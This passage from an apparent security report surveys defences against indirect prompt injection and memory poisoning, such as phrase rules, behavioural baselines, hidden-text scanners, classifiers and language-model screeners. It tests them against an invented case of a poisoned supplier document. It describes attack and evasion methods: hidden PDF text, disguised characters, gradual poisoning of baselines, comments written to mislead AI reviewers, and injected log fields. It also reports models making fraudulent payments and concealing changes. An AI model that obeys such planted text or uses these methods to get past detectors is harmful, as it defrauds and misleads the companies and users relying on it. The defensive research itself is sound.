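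Much of the planted text on the web is copied. Khodayari and colleagues grouped their 15,387 confirmed injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the total. The text also stays in place for a long time, as about two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. A rule based on last year's examples would still find a lot of this year's. However, the 95% figure probably overstates the repetition, because the team could count only texts that contained a phrase from its list.

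The copied texts are also weak attacks. The team gave 100 of them, each in four page formats, to 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), though about one run in eight ended in an error. So a simple rule removes many attacks that would probably have failed anyway, but it still seems worth using for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

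A short list of phrases can find more serious attempts too. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes how the security company Forcepoint searched for four trigger phrases. The search led to the discovery of ten verified injections on live websites, including attempts to steal access keys, delete files and make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani adds that the same phrases are common in articles by people trying to stop such attacks. To tell attacks from these articles, a detector has to consider context, such as whether the page hides the text from human readers and whether the text addresses an AI or quotes an example.

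Forcepoint and Google interpret this activity differently. Sewani found the same template on several domains and suggests that this is a sign of organised tooling. Google describes mostly individual site owners experimenting or playing pranks. Copying seems the simpler explanation for the shared template, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. Some of Forcepoint's ten cases also look more like jokes at the expense of AI agents, including one that asks for a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and says that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

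Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, has better evidence of an organised campaign. On a fake documentation page for a software library, the security company found instructions for AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. It traced the page to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where ten repositories linked to similar fake websites. Zscaler gave its detection signature a name, as antivirus companies do with malware, and published the websites' addresses, which defenders can block however the attacker words the pages.

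Such lists cover only what someone has already found. Unit 42 had listed one of Forcepoint's ten websites in March, so a company that relied on that list would have blocked that site but not the other nine.

Zscaler's second case was a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text contained a common phrase for overriding a model's instructions, followed by an instruction to treat the site as the authoritative one. The site's data for search engines also falsely named the real company's domain as the site's publisher. A rule matching the override phrase could remove the whole page, including the false publisher claim. If the page had contained only that claim, the rule would have had nothing to match.

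Zscaler also had an AI agent visit the sites in an isolated environment, using 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment, so a defender watching for a payment would have recorded nothing with the other 22. Only 2 models rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, each under different conditions, and none did so when the agent also had the real site for comparison. A sandbox that includes a model can detect an instruction that an ordinary sandbox would miss, but the result depends on the model and on what else it has read.

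Some attackers already try to evade phrase filters. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts, all asking an AI reviewer to approve it. They used look-alike letters, invisible characters, encodings, split sentences and several languages. Unit 42 warns that one version that gets past a security tool may be enough. That holds if the tool deletes the matching passages and passes on the rest, but a tool that rejects the whole page after any match has 24 chances to find one. Such disguises are uncommon so far. Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the techniques in its data as social engineering, such as posing as an authority or a compliance test, and only 2.1% as instructions in several languages.

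### The supplier's document in a scanner

Suppose the manufacturer scans every file that arrives on its shared drive. The supplier's document is new, so its hash doesn't match any known malicious file. Pattern rules for malware find no malicious code, and the sandbox records a word processor displaying twelve pages. If the supplier uploads the file through the manufacturer's website, a web application firewall may check the request, but it will find no database command. These results are all correct, because neither version of the document contains malware.

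Phrase rules might catch version B if they run on the plain text that the parser produces. A modern Word file is a compressed archive, so a search of its raw bytes will not normally find a sentence inside it. Ideally, the rules run before the system splits the text into chunks, since a split could cut a phrase in two. If the supplier copied a known template, a rule can then stop the document before it reaches the index. A rule might also match the request to send data to an outside address, but genuine delivery terms often include requests to send documents somewhere. If the supplier wrote the instruction afresh as an ordinary administrative note, the scanner would probably miss it.

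A rough calculation suggests that the rules would still be worth running. The drive in the earlier example held 100,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned. If all 10 contained instructions, rules that found 14% of attacks, like Corll's, would catch one or two. If the rules flagged harmless documents as rarely as the phrases that Khodayari and colleagues used, they would produce about one false alarm. The detector in that example caught nine or ten poisoned documents but also flagged about 1,000 harmless ones. The two rates for the rules come from different rule sets and from material unlike company files, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A folder of security training material would add false alarms.

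Version A contains no instruction for a signature to match. The manufacturer could write a rule to flag any mention of invoices and second approvals, but it would match the topic whether or not the claim was true, so it would also flag the genuine payment policy. It would also miss a supplier who wrote "a single signature is sufficient". A rule limited to the supplier folder might be useful, because suppliers have little reason to state the manufacturer's internal approval rules. A match there could send the document to the finance department. This rule would rely on who uploaded the file, since the same sentence in the finance department's own folder might be true.

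Signatures become more useful once someone has identified the poisoned document. A search for its hash will find exact copies in mailboxes, on other drives and in backups, and a search for a distinctive sentence will find most of its passages in the index. Neither will find a note the assistant has saved in its own words about the supplier's payment terms.

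## What behavioural baselines can and cannot flag

Behavioural baselining flags activity that is unusual for a particular user, machine or program. Unlike a signature scanner, which finds only what resembles a known attack, it can detect a new attack, provided the attack changes something that the monitor measures.

### How a baseline scores activity

Anomaly detection is the general name for this method. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) applies it to accounts and devices. Endpoint monitoring runs on individual computers and records events such as a program starting, a file changing or a connection opening. Many endpoint products compare these events with what is normal for the machine.

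According to Splunk, which sells a UEBA product, such software extracts features from logs, such as how often someone logs in or how much data they access, and builds a baseline for each user or device. It then measures how far new activity deviates from the baseline and assigns a risk score.

Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, compares each account with its own history, with similar accounts and with the whole organisation. Its models of particular activities typically train on 7 to 21 days of events. Microsoft also lists yes-or-no flags, such as whether a user has opened a resource for the first time in 180 days. These features all describe who did something, from where, with which application and how often, but not what a document claims.

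The simplest score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new measurement, μ is the average of past measurements, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Commercial products use more elaborate models, but the simple score is enough to show the problem.

Suppose the manufacturer monitors the nightly job that indexes its shared drive, and raises an alert when any score exceeds 3. The job normally indexes about 400 new or changed files. On the night it picks up the supplier's document, it indexes 412.

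| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Score without the document | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files indexed | 400 | 60 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Data read | 820 MB | 130 MB | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Running time | 38 min | 4 min | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The poisoned document barely moves any score. Five documents, the number Zou and colleagues planted per question, would raise the file score by 0.08. An attacker would have to add about 170 files that night to trigger an alert. A threshold low enough to distinguish 412 files from 411 would also flag about four in ten ordinary nights, and the alert wouldn't identify the poisoned file.

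### Why the attack looks normal

The indexing job behaves as usual when it ingests poisoned content, so its activity gives a monitor nothing to flag. Measuring more kinds of activity might help, but evidence from AI agents is discouraging. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on 605 harmless agent sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Classifiers that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, reached an AUROC of about 0.64, while those that used embeddings of the text exceeded 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

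Zavrak explains that the attacks mainly changed the content of the tool calls and left their structure alone. The classifiers also learned from labelled attacks, which a baseline does not, so a baseline built on the same metadata would probably do worse. The result for text may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so a classifier could have learned to recognise that model's writing.

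In a second test, behaviour was more useful for detecting attacks, but an attacker could remove much of the signal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested a detector with ten behavioural features, such as session length and the variety of tools used. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. Much of that performance came from the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the share of attacks caught by a related detector fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer texts would still have fooled an agent.

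In version B, the assistant also has permission to read the files and send the email, as the planted instruction asks. Of the 21 UEBA rules that Microsoft lists for Sentinel, 16 concern sign-ins, accounts or permissions. These rules are suited to detecting an intruder who has stolen a password or gained new rights, but nobody steals a password in version B.

A behavioural baseline measures what is usual, not what is allowed, so it can flag an action that the assistant is permitted to take. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson names the detection of abused privileges as one of the promises of anomaly detection. If the assistant has never written to an outside address, its first such email will stand out even though the company permits it. The attack stays hidden only if the permitted action is also common. What counts as common depends on whether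 the assistant works under each employee's account, which adds its actions to that person's history, or under one shared account, which mixes everybody's requests together.

When an agent's work is varied, a behavioural baseline treats a wider range of actions as normal. Suppose a billing program and an AI assistant each send an average of 30 emails a day, with standard deviations of 2 and 20. If the alert threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, the billing program triggers an alert above 36 emails and the assistant above 90. On an average day, an attacker could make the assistant send 50 extra emails without triggering an alert.

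A baseline that covers too narrow a range of normal behaviour causes false alarms. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a prompt injection detector that compared a language model's responses with statistics of its normal ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 in an early test, but its false positive rate rose to 92% when the inputs became realistically diverse. Comparing each response only with the baseline for the same test prompt cut the rate to 30%, and the detector still caught all the strong attacks. This requires repeated prompts, however, and employees seldom phrase a question the same way twice. A false positive rate of 30% would also be far too high for daily use.

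In version A, the harm comes from the answer's content. A monitor may record that an accounts clerk asked a question at 10:14 and received a 60-word answer, but those details would be equally normal whether the answer was true or false.

The manufacturer could instead build a baseline from the assistant's answers, by asking it the same hundred questions about company rules every night and flagging any answer that changed. This would catch version A only if one of the questions covered this supplier's invoices, and a real change of policy would also raise an alert. If the payments system records approvals, a baseline there could flag the first of this supplier's invoices to go through with only one approval. Both checks require someone to decide in advance which facts matter, which is hard to do for everything a company's files might say.

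### When almost every alert is false

Some attacks do change a measured quantity, but an analyst still has to pick out the real alerts from the false ones. Axelsson considered a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. By the precision formula given earlier, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

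Axelsson found only one suitable study, and both anomaly detectors in it missed this target by a factor of at least ten. The arithmetic still applies, although those detectors are now very old. Suppose the manufacturer monitors ten measures for each of 500 accounts and sets the alert threshold at 3. If the measures follow a normal distribution, each will exceed the threshold by chance about once in 740 days, which gives roughly seven false alerts a day across the company. If one real attack a month also triggers an alert, about 1 alert in 200 will be real. Real activity often has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so there could be more false alerts than this.

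Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem in detectors for hijacked AI agents. They examined eleven published evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test cases, then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 would produce 12 false alerts for every real one if 2% of sessions were under attack. At 0.1%, about 1 alert in 250 would be real. At the 2% rate, precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

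In March 2026, Microsoft discontinued two of Sentinel's anomaly detections, citing the "low quality of results". Both looked for the random-looking domain names that some malware generates.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why anomaly detectors that do well in research often disappoint in operation. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to what it has already seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise activity that is new to it. Anomaly detection works in a closed world, where the training data covers everything normal, but real networks keep producing activity that is new and harmless. An alert also shows only that something is unusual, so an analyst still has to work out what it means.

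Companies keep connecting AI agents to new tools, which a behavioural baseline has not seen before. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors as if every tool were new by hiding the tool names that the detectors had learned to use. One detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names during training kept the second detector's rate at about 5% to 7%, although the detector still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless sessions.

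Detectors transferred even less well to a different test collection. Those trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents. The failures included a detector that read the full text, although the same method was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself. In both collections it had learned features of how the data were made, such as fixed attack phrases. A company that buys a detector with excellent test results should therefore test it on the company's own records before relying on it.

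One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user never set. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but with the open model that Abbasi and colleagues used, fewer than one in ten alerts would be real at a 2% attack rate. AlignmentCheck compares actions with the user's request rather than with past activity, so it comes closer to judging the actual problem in version B.

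### Poison that waits in memory

In memory poisoning, an assistant saves a false note from an outside text and relies on it in a later session, perhaps weeks afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes memory as a state that each session inherits from the one before. The assistant may do nothing harmful in the session where it reads the poisoned text, then do harm in a later session without reading any outside text, because the false note is now in its own memory.

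As Chu warned, the session that saves a poisoned note and the later session that uses it may both look normal, because saving and using notes are routine. A monitor that scores each session separately does not connect the two. Connecting them requires records that link text to later actions, which tools such as AgentSight try to provide.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each stage of the attack on six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers planted instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then tested the false memories in new conversations. Some memories were meant to change what the assistant said, and others how it used tools. The table gives the range across the models when each used memory it had written itself.

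| Stage | Memories that affect conversation | Memories that affect tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Model saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| System retrieves it for a related question | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Model relies on it after retrieval | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Whole attack succeeds, related question | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| Whole attack succeeds, unrelated question | 0–1% | 0–5% |

The last row matters most for monitoring. The memory has almost no effect until somebody asks about its subject, so watching the assistant closely for a few days after it reads a suspicious document may reveal nothing. The researchers tested new conversations rather than waiting weeks, but a stored note stays until someone deletes it or the system replaces it.

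Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figures for tool use, saving only 6.5% of those memories. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and the false memory took hold in 24 of 25 cases on each. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often a typical attempt would succeed.

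*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a similar overall figure, with an average success rate of about 50% for six classes of memory poisoning tested on two agents. It attributes the weakness partly to agents retrieving stored entries without checking where they came from, and reports that existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem.

People already attempt this outside laboratories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 real companies, not criminal groups. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

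These are counts of attempts. Microsoft says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It illustrates the possible harm with a fictional finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, receives a biased recommendation for a large contract. The report doesn't document a real loss of that kind.

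A behavioural baseline would be unlikely to flag this click, because employees ordinarily open popular AI assistants from web pages. The signature methods from the previous section work better, since the planted request is in the link itself. Microsoft recommends searching for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Its sample searches cover a week of events and can extend to 30 days, so they would miss a click from six weeks earlier. For a click that old, the stored memories are a better place to look.

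The security company Forcepoint proposes checking each memory before the assistant relies on it. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, each entry would carry a record of its source and a risk score. An unfamiliar vendor or web domain would raise the score, as would wording intended to shape future behaviour. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold it until the user confirmed it. This applies a baseline to the content of memories, and the system would give extra weight to payment instructions. It might therefore hold the supplier's false rule about approvals for review if the assistant tried to save it. TechRadar gives no detection or false positive rates.

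### When the baseline learns the attack

A baseline has to keep learning, or it would soon flag every new employee and project. Microsoft describes behavioural models that continuously adapt to incoming data. If that data includes an attack, the models may adapt to the attack too.

In 2000, Axelsson listed among the problems of anomaly detection that an attacker might teach a system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examined this problem in detectors that retrain on new data as they run. It studied integrity attacks, which make a detector miss a real attack, rather than availability attacks, which make it raise many false alarms. The attacker feeds in a series of inputs so that, after retraining, the detector accepts the planned attack but still behaves normally on clean data. The detectors in that study were fairly hard to poison. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML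 Training for Evasion* now catalogues the technique, including a version in which the detector ignores an intrusion only when a chosen trigger is present.

An attacker can avoid an alert on the indexing job by adding files gradually. Adding 300 files in one night would bring the total to 700 and produce a score of 5. Suppose the attacker instead adds 10 files on the first night, 20 on the second and so on, while the monitor recalculates its baseline from the previous 21 nights. By the thirtieth night the job indexes 700 files, but the baseline average has risen to 590 and the standard deviation to about 85. The score is now about 1.3, so an alert is unlikely. A second baseline that stayed fixed for several months would expose the change, but it would also raise more false alarms as the business grew.

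The supplier in the invented case doesn't need this, because a single document doesn't trigger an alert. Accidental contamination is probably a more common problem. If the assistant is already sending data to an outside address when the company installs its monitor, the training period will include those messages. Even after training, a first-contact flag can fire only once for an address until the lookback period expires, so if an analyst dismisses that alert, later messages to the same address won't trigger the flag again during that period.

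### What a baseline does catch

Baselines are most useful when planted text makes a system do something it rarely or never does. Microsoft lists detections for unusually large uploads, first-time bulk access to stored data and connections that repeat at regular intervals, a common sign of malware reporting to its operator. The next table applies such measures to the invented manufacturer.

| Event | What a baseline could flag | Likely false alarms |
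|---|---|---|
| Assistant emails a new outside address | First contact with that recipient | New customers and suppliers |
| Assistant reads thousands of files for one request | Volume far above its usual range | Audits and large searches |
| Assistant uses a tool for the first time | New action for that account | New features and projects |
| Indexing job contacts an unfamiliar server | First contact by a program with fixed routines | Software updates and server moves |
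| Supplier uploads hundreds of files | Volume far above that supplier's usual range | A new product catalogue |
| Clerk acts on a false answer | Usually nothing | None |

The first two events could occur in version B. A baseline could also have flagged the new domain used in GeminiJack, the attack on Google's assistant, if the company logged web requests. EchoLeak sent its data through a Microsoft service that a customer's computers contacted all the time, so the service would probably not have appeared on a list of first-time destinations.

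How well these measures work depends largely on how narrow the baseline is. The manufacturer could give the indexing job its own account and divide the assistant's work among several accounts with different duties. An account used only to draft replies to suppliers has little reason to open payroll files, so its first attempt would be much easier to spot than if one account handled all the assistant's work. The indexing job is even simpler, and if it contacts the same three servers every night, a connection to a fourth deserves an alert even if it carries very little data.

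## Inspecting the text of each document

A detector that reads the document can run as soon as the parser produces plain text, before anything reaches the index. It doesn't need the history of the supplier's account, and it can work before any harmful action occurs. It suits version B better than version A.

### Text that people cannot see

When an employee opens the supplier's file, a viewer program draws each page as an image. The ingestion pipeline usually extracts the text directly, so the employee and the model may read different things. In a PDF, the font determines the shape that appears on the page, while programs that extract text use a separate table to look up which letter the shape stands for. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the format separates the shape from the letter to support searching, copying and screen readers, and that the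 PDF standard doesn't require the two to match.

An attacker can hide words from the employee by using white letters on a white page, tiny type, or text that lies under an image or beyond the page's edge. The attacker can also leave every word visible but have the file give the parser different words. A filter for hidden text misses this because nothing on the page is hidden.

Liu and Ming built documents with 25 kinds of mismatch and asked seven commercial AI services to summarise them or answer questions about them. Each service repeated planted text from at least 12 kinds, and the most exposed did so for 21. When they removed the mismatches, none of 1,260 control runs produced the planted text. The planted text consisted of plain claims rather than instructions, so an attacker could use the same methods to plant a false payment rule.

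PhantomLint, a tool that Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes, compares the two views of a document. It takes a PDF or web page as input and divides the extracted text into blocks. An embedding model then compares each block with ten stock phrases, such as "give a positive review". If part of a block resembles one of them, the tool renders that small area of the page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from images. It reports the words that meet both conditions:

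alarm = suspicious words ∩ (extracted words − words that OCR finds)

The second condition prevents alarms about articles that openly quote an injection, which were a major problem for phrase rules. Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents.

| Test documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files, covering nine hiding techniques | 26 | Hidden prompt found in all |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 | 3 flagged, all false alarms |
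| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Hidden prompt found in all |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | None flagged |

The false positive rate on the conference papers was 0.092%. At that rate, the manufacturer's drive of 100,000 documents would produce about 92 false alarms, few enough to check by hand.

The perfect detection rate is less convincing. Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts, and several of those phrases closely match the tool's own list. An instruction worded differently might not match the list, and the tool would then never examine the page image. The default list mostly covers peer reviews and job applications and has no phrase about sending data, so PhantomLint might well miss version B. The conference's organisers had also reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The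 authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

The manufacturer could drop the phrase check and report every mismatch. That would catch more attacks, but it would also flag more OCR errors, which caused all three false alarms. It would also be slow. Even with the phrase check, PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so a night's 400 new files could take more than seven hours.

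Liu and Ming wrote a faster scanner that checks for file structures that make a mismatch possible, without rendering the page. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR on the same hardware. Among 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web, it flagged 0.46% for substituted text and 0.48% for hidden text. Fonts without a complete letter table triggered more flags, on 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 of these and found them all harmless. They recommend comparing the two views of a flagged file rather than blocking it on the flag alone.

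A service can also give the model only what appears on the rendered page, instead of extracted text. Google's Gemini web chat seemed to do this for documents of up to 80 pages. None of the 25 mismatches worked at those lengths, but 21 worked at 120 pages. Liu and Ming suggest that the service may switch to text extraction for long files to save money. Users received no notice of the change, and an attacker can easily add pages.

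A model that reads images can also follow an instruction inside one. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, warns that a detector limited to embedded text may miss attacks in the rendered pixels, while one limited to OCR may miss hidden content. PhantomLint starts from the extracted text, so it would not find an instruction that appears only in an image.

### Trained classifiers

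An instruction in visible text can be just as harmful as a hidden one if nobody reads that part of the document. A classifier can be trained to detect instructions whether or not a person could see them.

Meta's PromptGuard is a well-known example. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta built the first version by further training a small language model of 86 million parameters on labelled examples. The model scores a piece of text for indirect prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety training. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks text that scores above it.

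A classifier can recognise wording that no rule contains if it resembles the training examples. But it can also learn to associate attacks with the wrong features. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested an early PromptGuard, which caught every attack of one advanced type but also flagged between 60% and 100% of harmless inputs, depending on the task. When Shire and Kim tested PromptGuard 2, it detected only 37% of injections and still flagged 15% of harmless texts on topics such as security and prompt design. The tests used different data, so they don't show how much the classifier changed.

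Shire and Kim also trained their own classifiers. On ordinary test data, the best one had an F1 score of 0.988 (F1 combines precision and detection rate, and 1 is perfect) and flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts. But it flagged 31% of harmless texts about security and similar topics from public collections. Raising the threshold could reduce that rate only to about 23% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

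A threshold can't fix such errors because the classifier makes them with high confidence. In one training run, it gave about a third of the harmless texts in this stress test a score of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim then trained it on additional harmless texts that resembled attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on examples they had written themselves, but many remained on texts from public sources. A manufacturer would have many harmless documents that resemble attacks, such as the IT department's security guides or a supplier's letter asking customers to disregard the previous price list.

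Longer documents add to the false alarms. Shire and Kim's best classifier reads at most 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) at a time, so the supplier's twelve pages would need about 16 passes. If each piece of a harmless document had an independent 1.2% chance of raising an alarm, the whole document would have about an 18% chance. The real figure would probably be lower because pieces of the same document resemble each other, but a rate measured on short prompts still understates how many documents would be flagged.

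In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection. Training rewarded it for labelling each page correctly and for scoring the poisoned copy higher than the clean one. Both copies have the same topic and layout, so the classifier can only use the injection to tell them apart.

On new pages in HTML, the format that websites send, BrowseSafe-Guard detected about 98% of attacks and flagged 1.4% of clean pages. On the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it detected about 94% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of the clean ones. Because results can change with the format even when the injections are identical, a company should test a classifier on its own parser's output, even if the published results look excellent.

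Some requests, such as the one in the EchoLeak email, are hard to classify in any format. For example, "please forward the current price list to this address" may or may not be an attack, depending on who wrote it and who owns the address. A classifier that receives only the sentence does not have that information.

### A test with a known answer

Known-answer detection uses a model's tendency to follow injected instructions as a way to find them. The detector generates a random string, called the key, and asks a test model to repeat it once while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the document. If the document is harmless, the model should repeat the key. If the document contains an instruction, the model may follow that instead and fail to produce the key. The rule is

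flag document x if k does not appear in g(s + x)

where k is the key, s is the request to repeat it, and g(s + x) is the test model's output after it receives the request and the document. The test model needs no access to files or email, so it can fail safely.

With an ordinary model, this method missed up to 21% of attacks of one advanced type and flagged up to 10% of harmless inputs. One problem is that a good model may resist the injection and repeat the key. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the test model in DataSentinel to be easier to mislead. Their training minimises

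loss = −(average L on poisoned texts) + β × (average L on clean texts)

Here L measures how far the model is from repeating the key, and β sets the balance between the two goals. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for failing to repeat the key when the text is poisoned. Before each round of training, a program searches for wording that lets a poisoned text pass the test and still mislead a second model, which stands in for the real application. The test model then trains on the resulting text. Three rounds were enough, and the whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor.

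DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks in any combination of tasks that the researchers tried. Across seven tasks, it flagged only one of 700 harmless inputs. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be about 0.8%, which would mean 800 false alarms on the manufacturer's drive. The inputs were also short, including text messages and single sentences. The researchers didn't test documents like a twelve-page contract, which might distract the test model even without an injection.

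The method failed when the attacker wanted the application to do its usual job but get the wrong answer. In one test, the application's task and the attacker's were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. DataSentinel missed 87% of these attacks after the researchers adapted them to the detector. The attacker did not need to give the model a new task, because carefully chosen wording could change its answer to the original one. The test model therefore had no competing instruction to follow and repeated its key.

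Attackers who can keep revising their text usually get past these detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against PromptGuard and two other classifiers, 71% of the time against a fourth, and in every test against DataSentinel.

### Asking a general language model

A company can also give the document to a general-purpose model and ask whether it contains instructions aimed at an AI system. The output is a yes or no, possibly with a reason. This method needs no training data, and the company can change the question whenever it learns of a new attack.

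Results used to be very poor. When Liu and colleagues put such a question to Mistral 7B, a small open model, it answered yes for 89% to 100% of harmless inputs. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested much newer models on 9,175 web pages, each with and without an injection. The next table gives results for HTML pages. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

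| Screener | Attacks detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

The general models either flagged many clean pages or missed many attacks. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 14,300 false alarms on the manufacturer's drive, and BrowseSafe-Guard about 1,350. Screening 100,000 pages would cost between $1,900 and $18,000 with the leading general models, and about $18 with BrowseSafe-Guard. Web pages contain many harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text, so the false positive rates might be lower on contracts and invoices.

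The detection rates are probably too high. Most of the injections came from real websites, but the researchers kept a page only if at least four of six votes by three language models identified an injection. Attacks that those models didn't recognise never entered the test. GPT-5.5 was one of the three, so the test favours it in particular.

The wording of the question may also matter a lot. When Chen and colleagues built the collection, Claude Sonnet 5 seems to have checked that the clean pages were harmless, yet it flagged a quarter of them in the test. All the general models received the same question, and a company could probably get better results by adapting it to its documents and the model it uses.

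A separate screening step is useful even if the same model later does the work, because a model can follow an injection during a task despite recognising it as an attack when screening. Chen and colleagues also had 15 models carry out tasks on the poisoned pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2%.

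### When the document targets the screener

A screening model reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to influence its verdict. In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on its hosting platform with thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers that presented the code as safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (April 2026) describes a test of whether such notices work. The company added varying amounts of misleading comments to 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, then had seven language models classify the results in 18,400 calls.

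| Condition | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average without added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files over 3 MB, with or without comments | 12–18% |

A few reassuring comments seemed to help the attacker, but a large number exposed the attack. The effect varied widely between models. One of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67% with 20 or fewer comments, while small numbers had little effect on one of the leading models.

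File size may account for part of the apparent effect. A handful of comments makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is fairly large, and the models missed most malicious code in very large files even without misleading comments. Cloudflare's comparison by percentage doesn't separate the effect of the comments from that of file size. All the scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment gives no false positive rate. The 99% figure could mean that the models understood the code, or only that they treated a large number of safety claims as suspicious.

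Cloudflare tested code, not knowledge-base documents. It recommends deleting comments before a model reads a script, which is safe because comments don't affect what a program does. A contract has no equivalent part that a defender could simply remove. The effect of size seems more likely to apply to documents, since one sentence in a 300-page manual is also easy to miss. Screening the manual in short sections would make the sentence more prominent, but would create more chances for false alarms.

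Sometimes the screener gives no usable verdict. With 1,000 added comments, some leading models in Cloudflare's test returned garbled text or refused to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused on 25% to 30% of pages in the tests by Chen and colleagues. It flagged 6.5% of the clean HTML pages it assessed, but counting refusals as alarms raised this to 23.6%. Letting through the pages it refused to assess would avoid the extra alarms, but an attacker could then get past the screener by provoking a refusal.

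The same problem affects the logs that security teams rely on. Some companies use language models to summarise their server logs, which contain text that outsiders chose. A web server typically records how each visitor's browser identifies itself, and a remote login server records the usernames people try. A stranger can put almost anything in these fields without knowing a password.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a blog post from the security company LevelBlue, demonstrates the result. Its author placed an instruction in each kind of field for the model to report a false source address and not mention the change. Two models, one for each kind of server, summarised the logs, and both gave the false address as fact. The post shows individual successes and doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell from it how often the attack would work.

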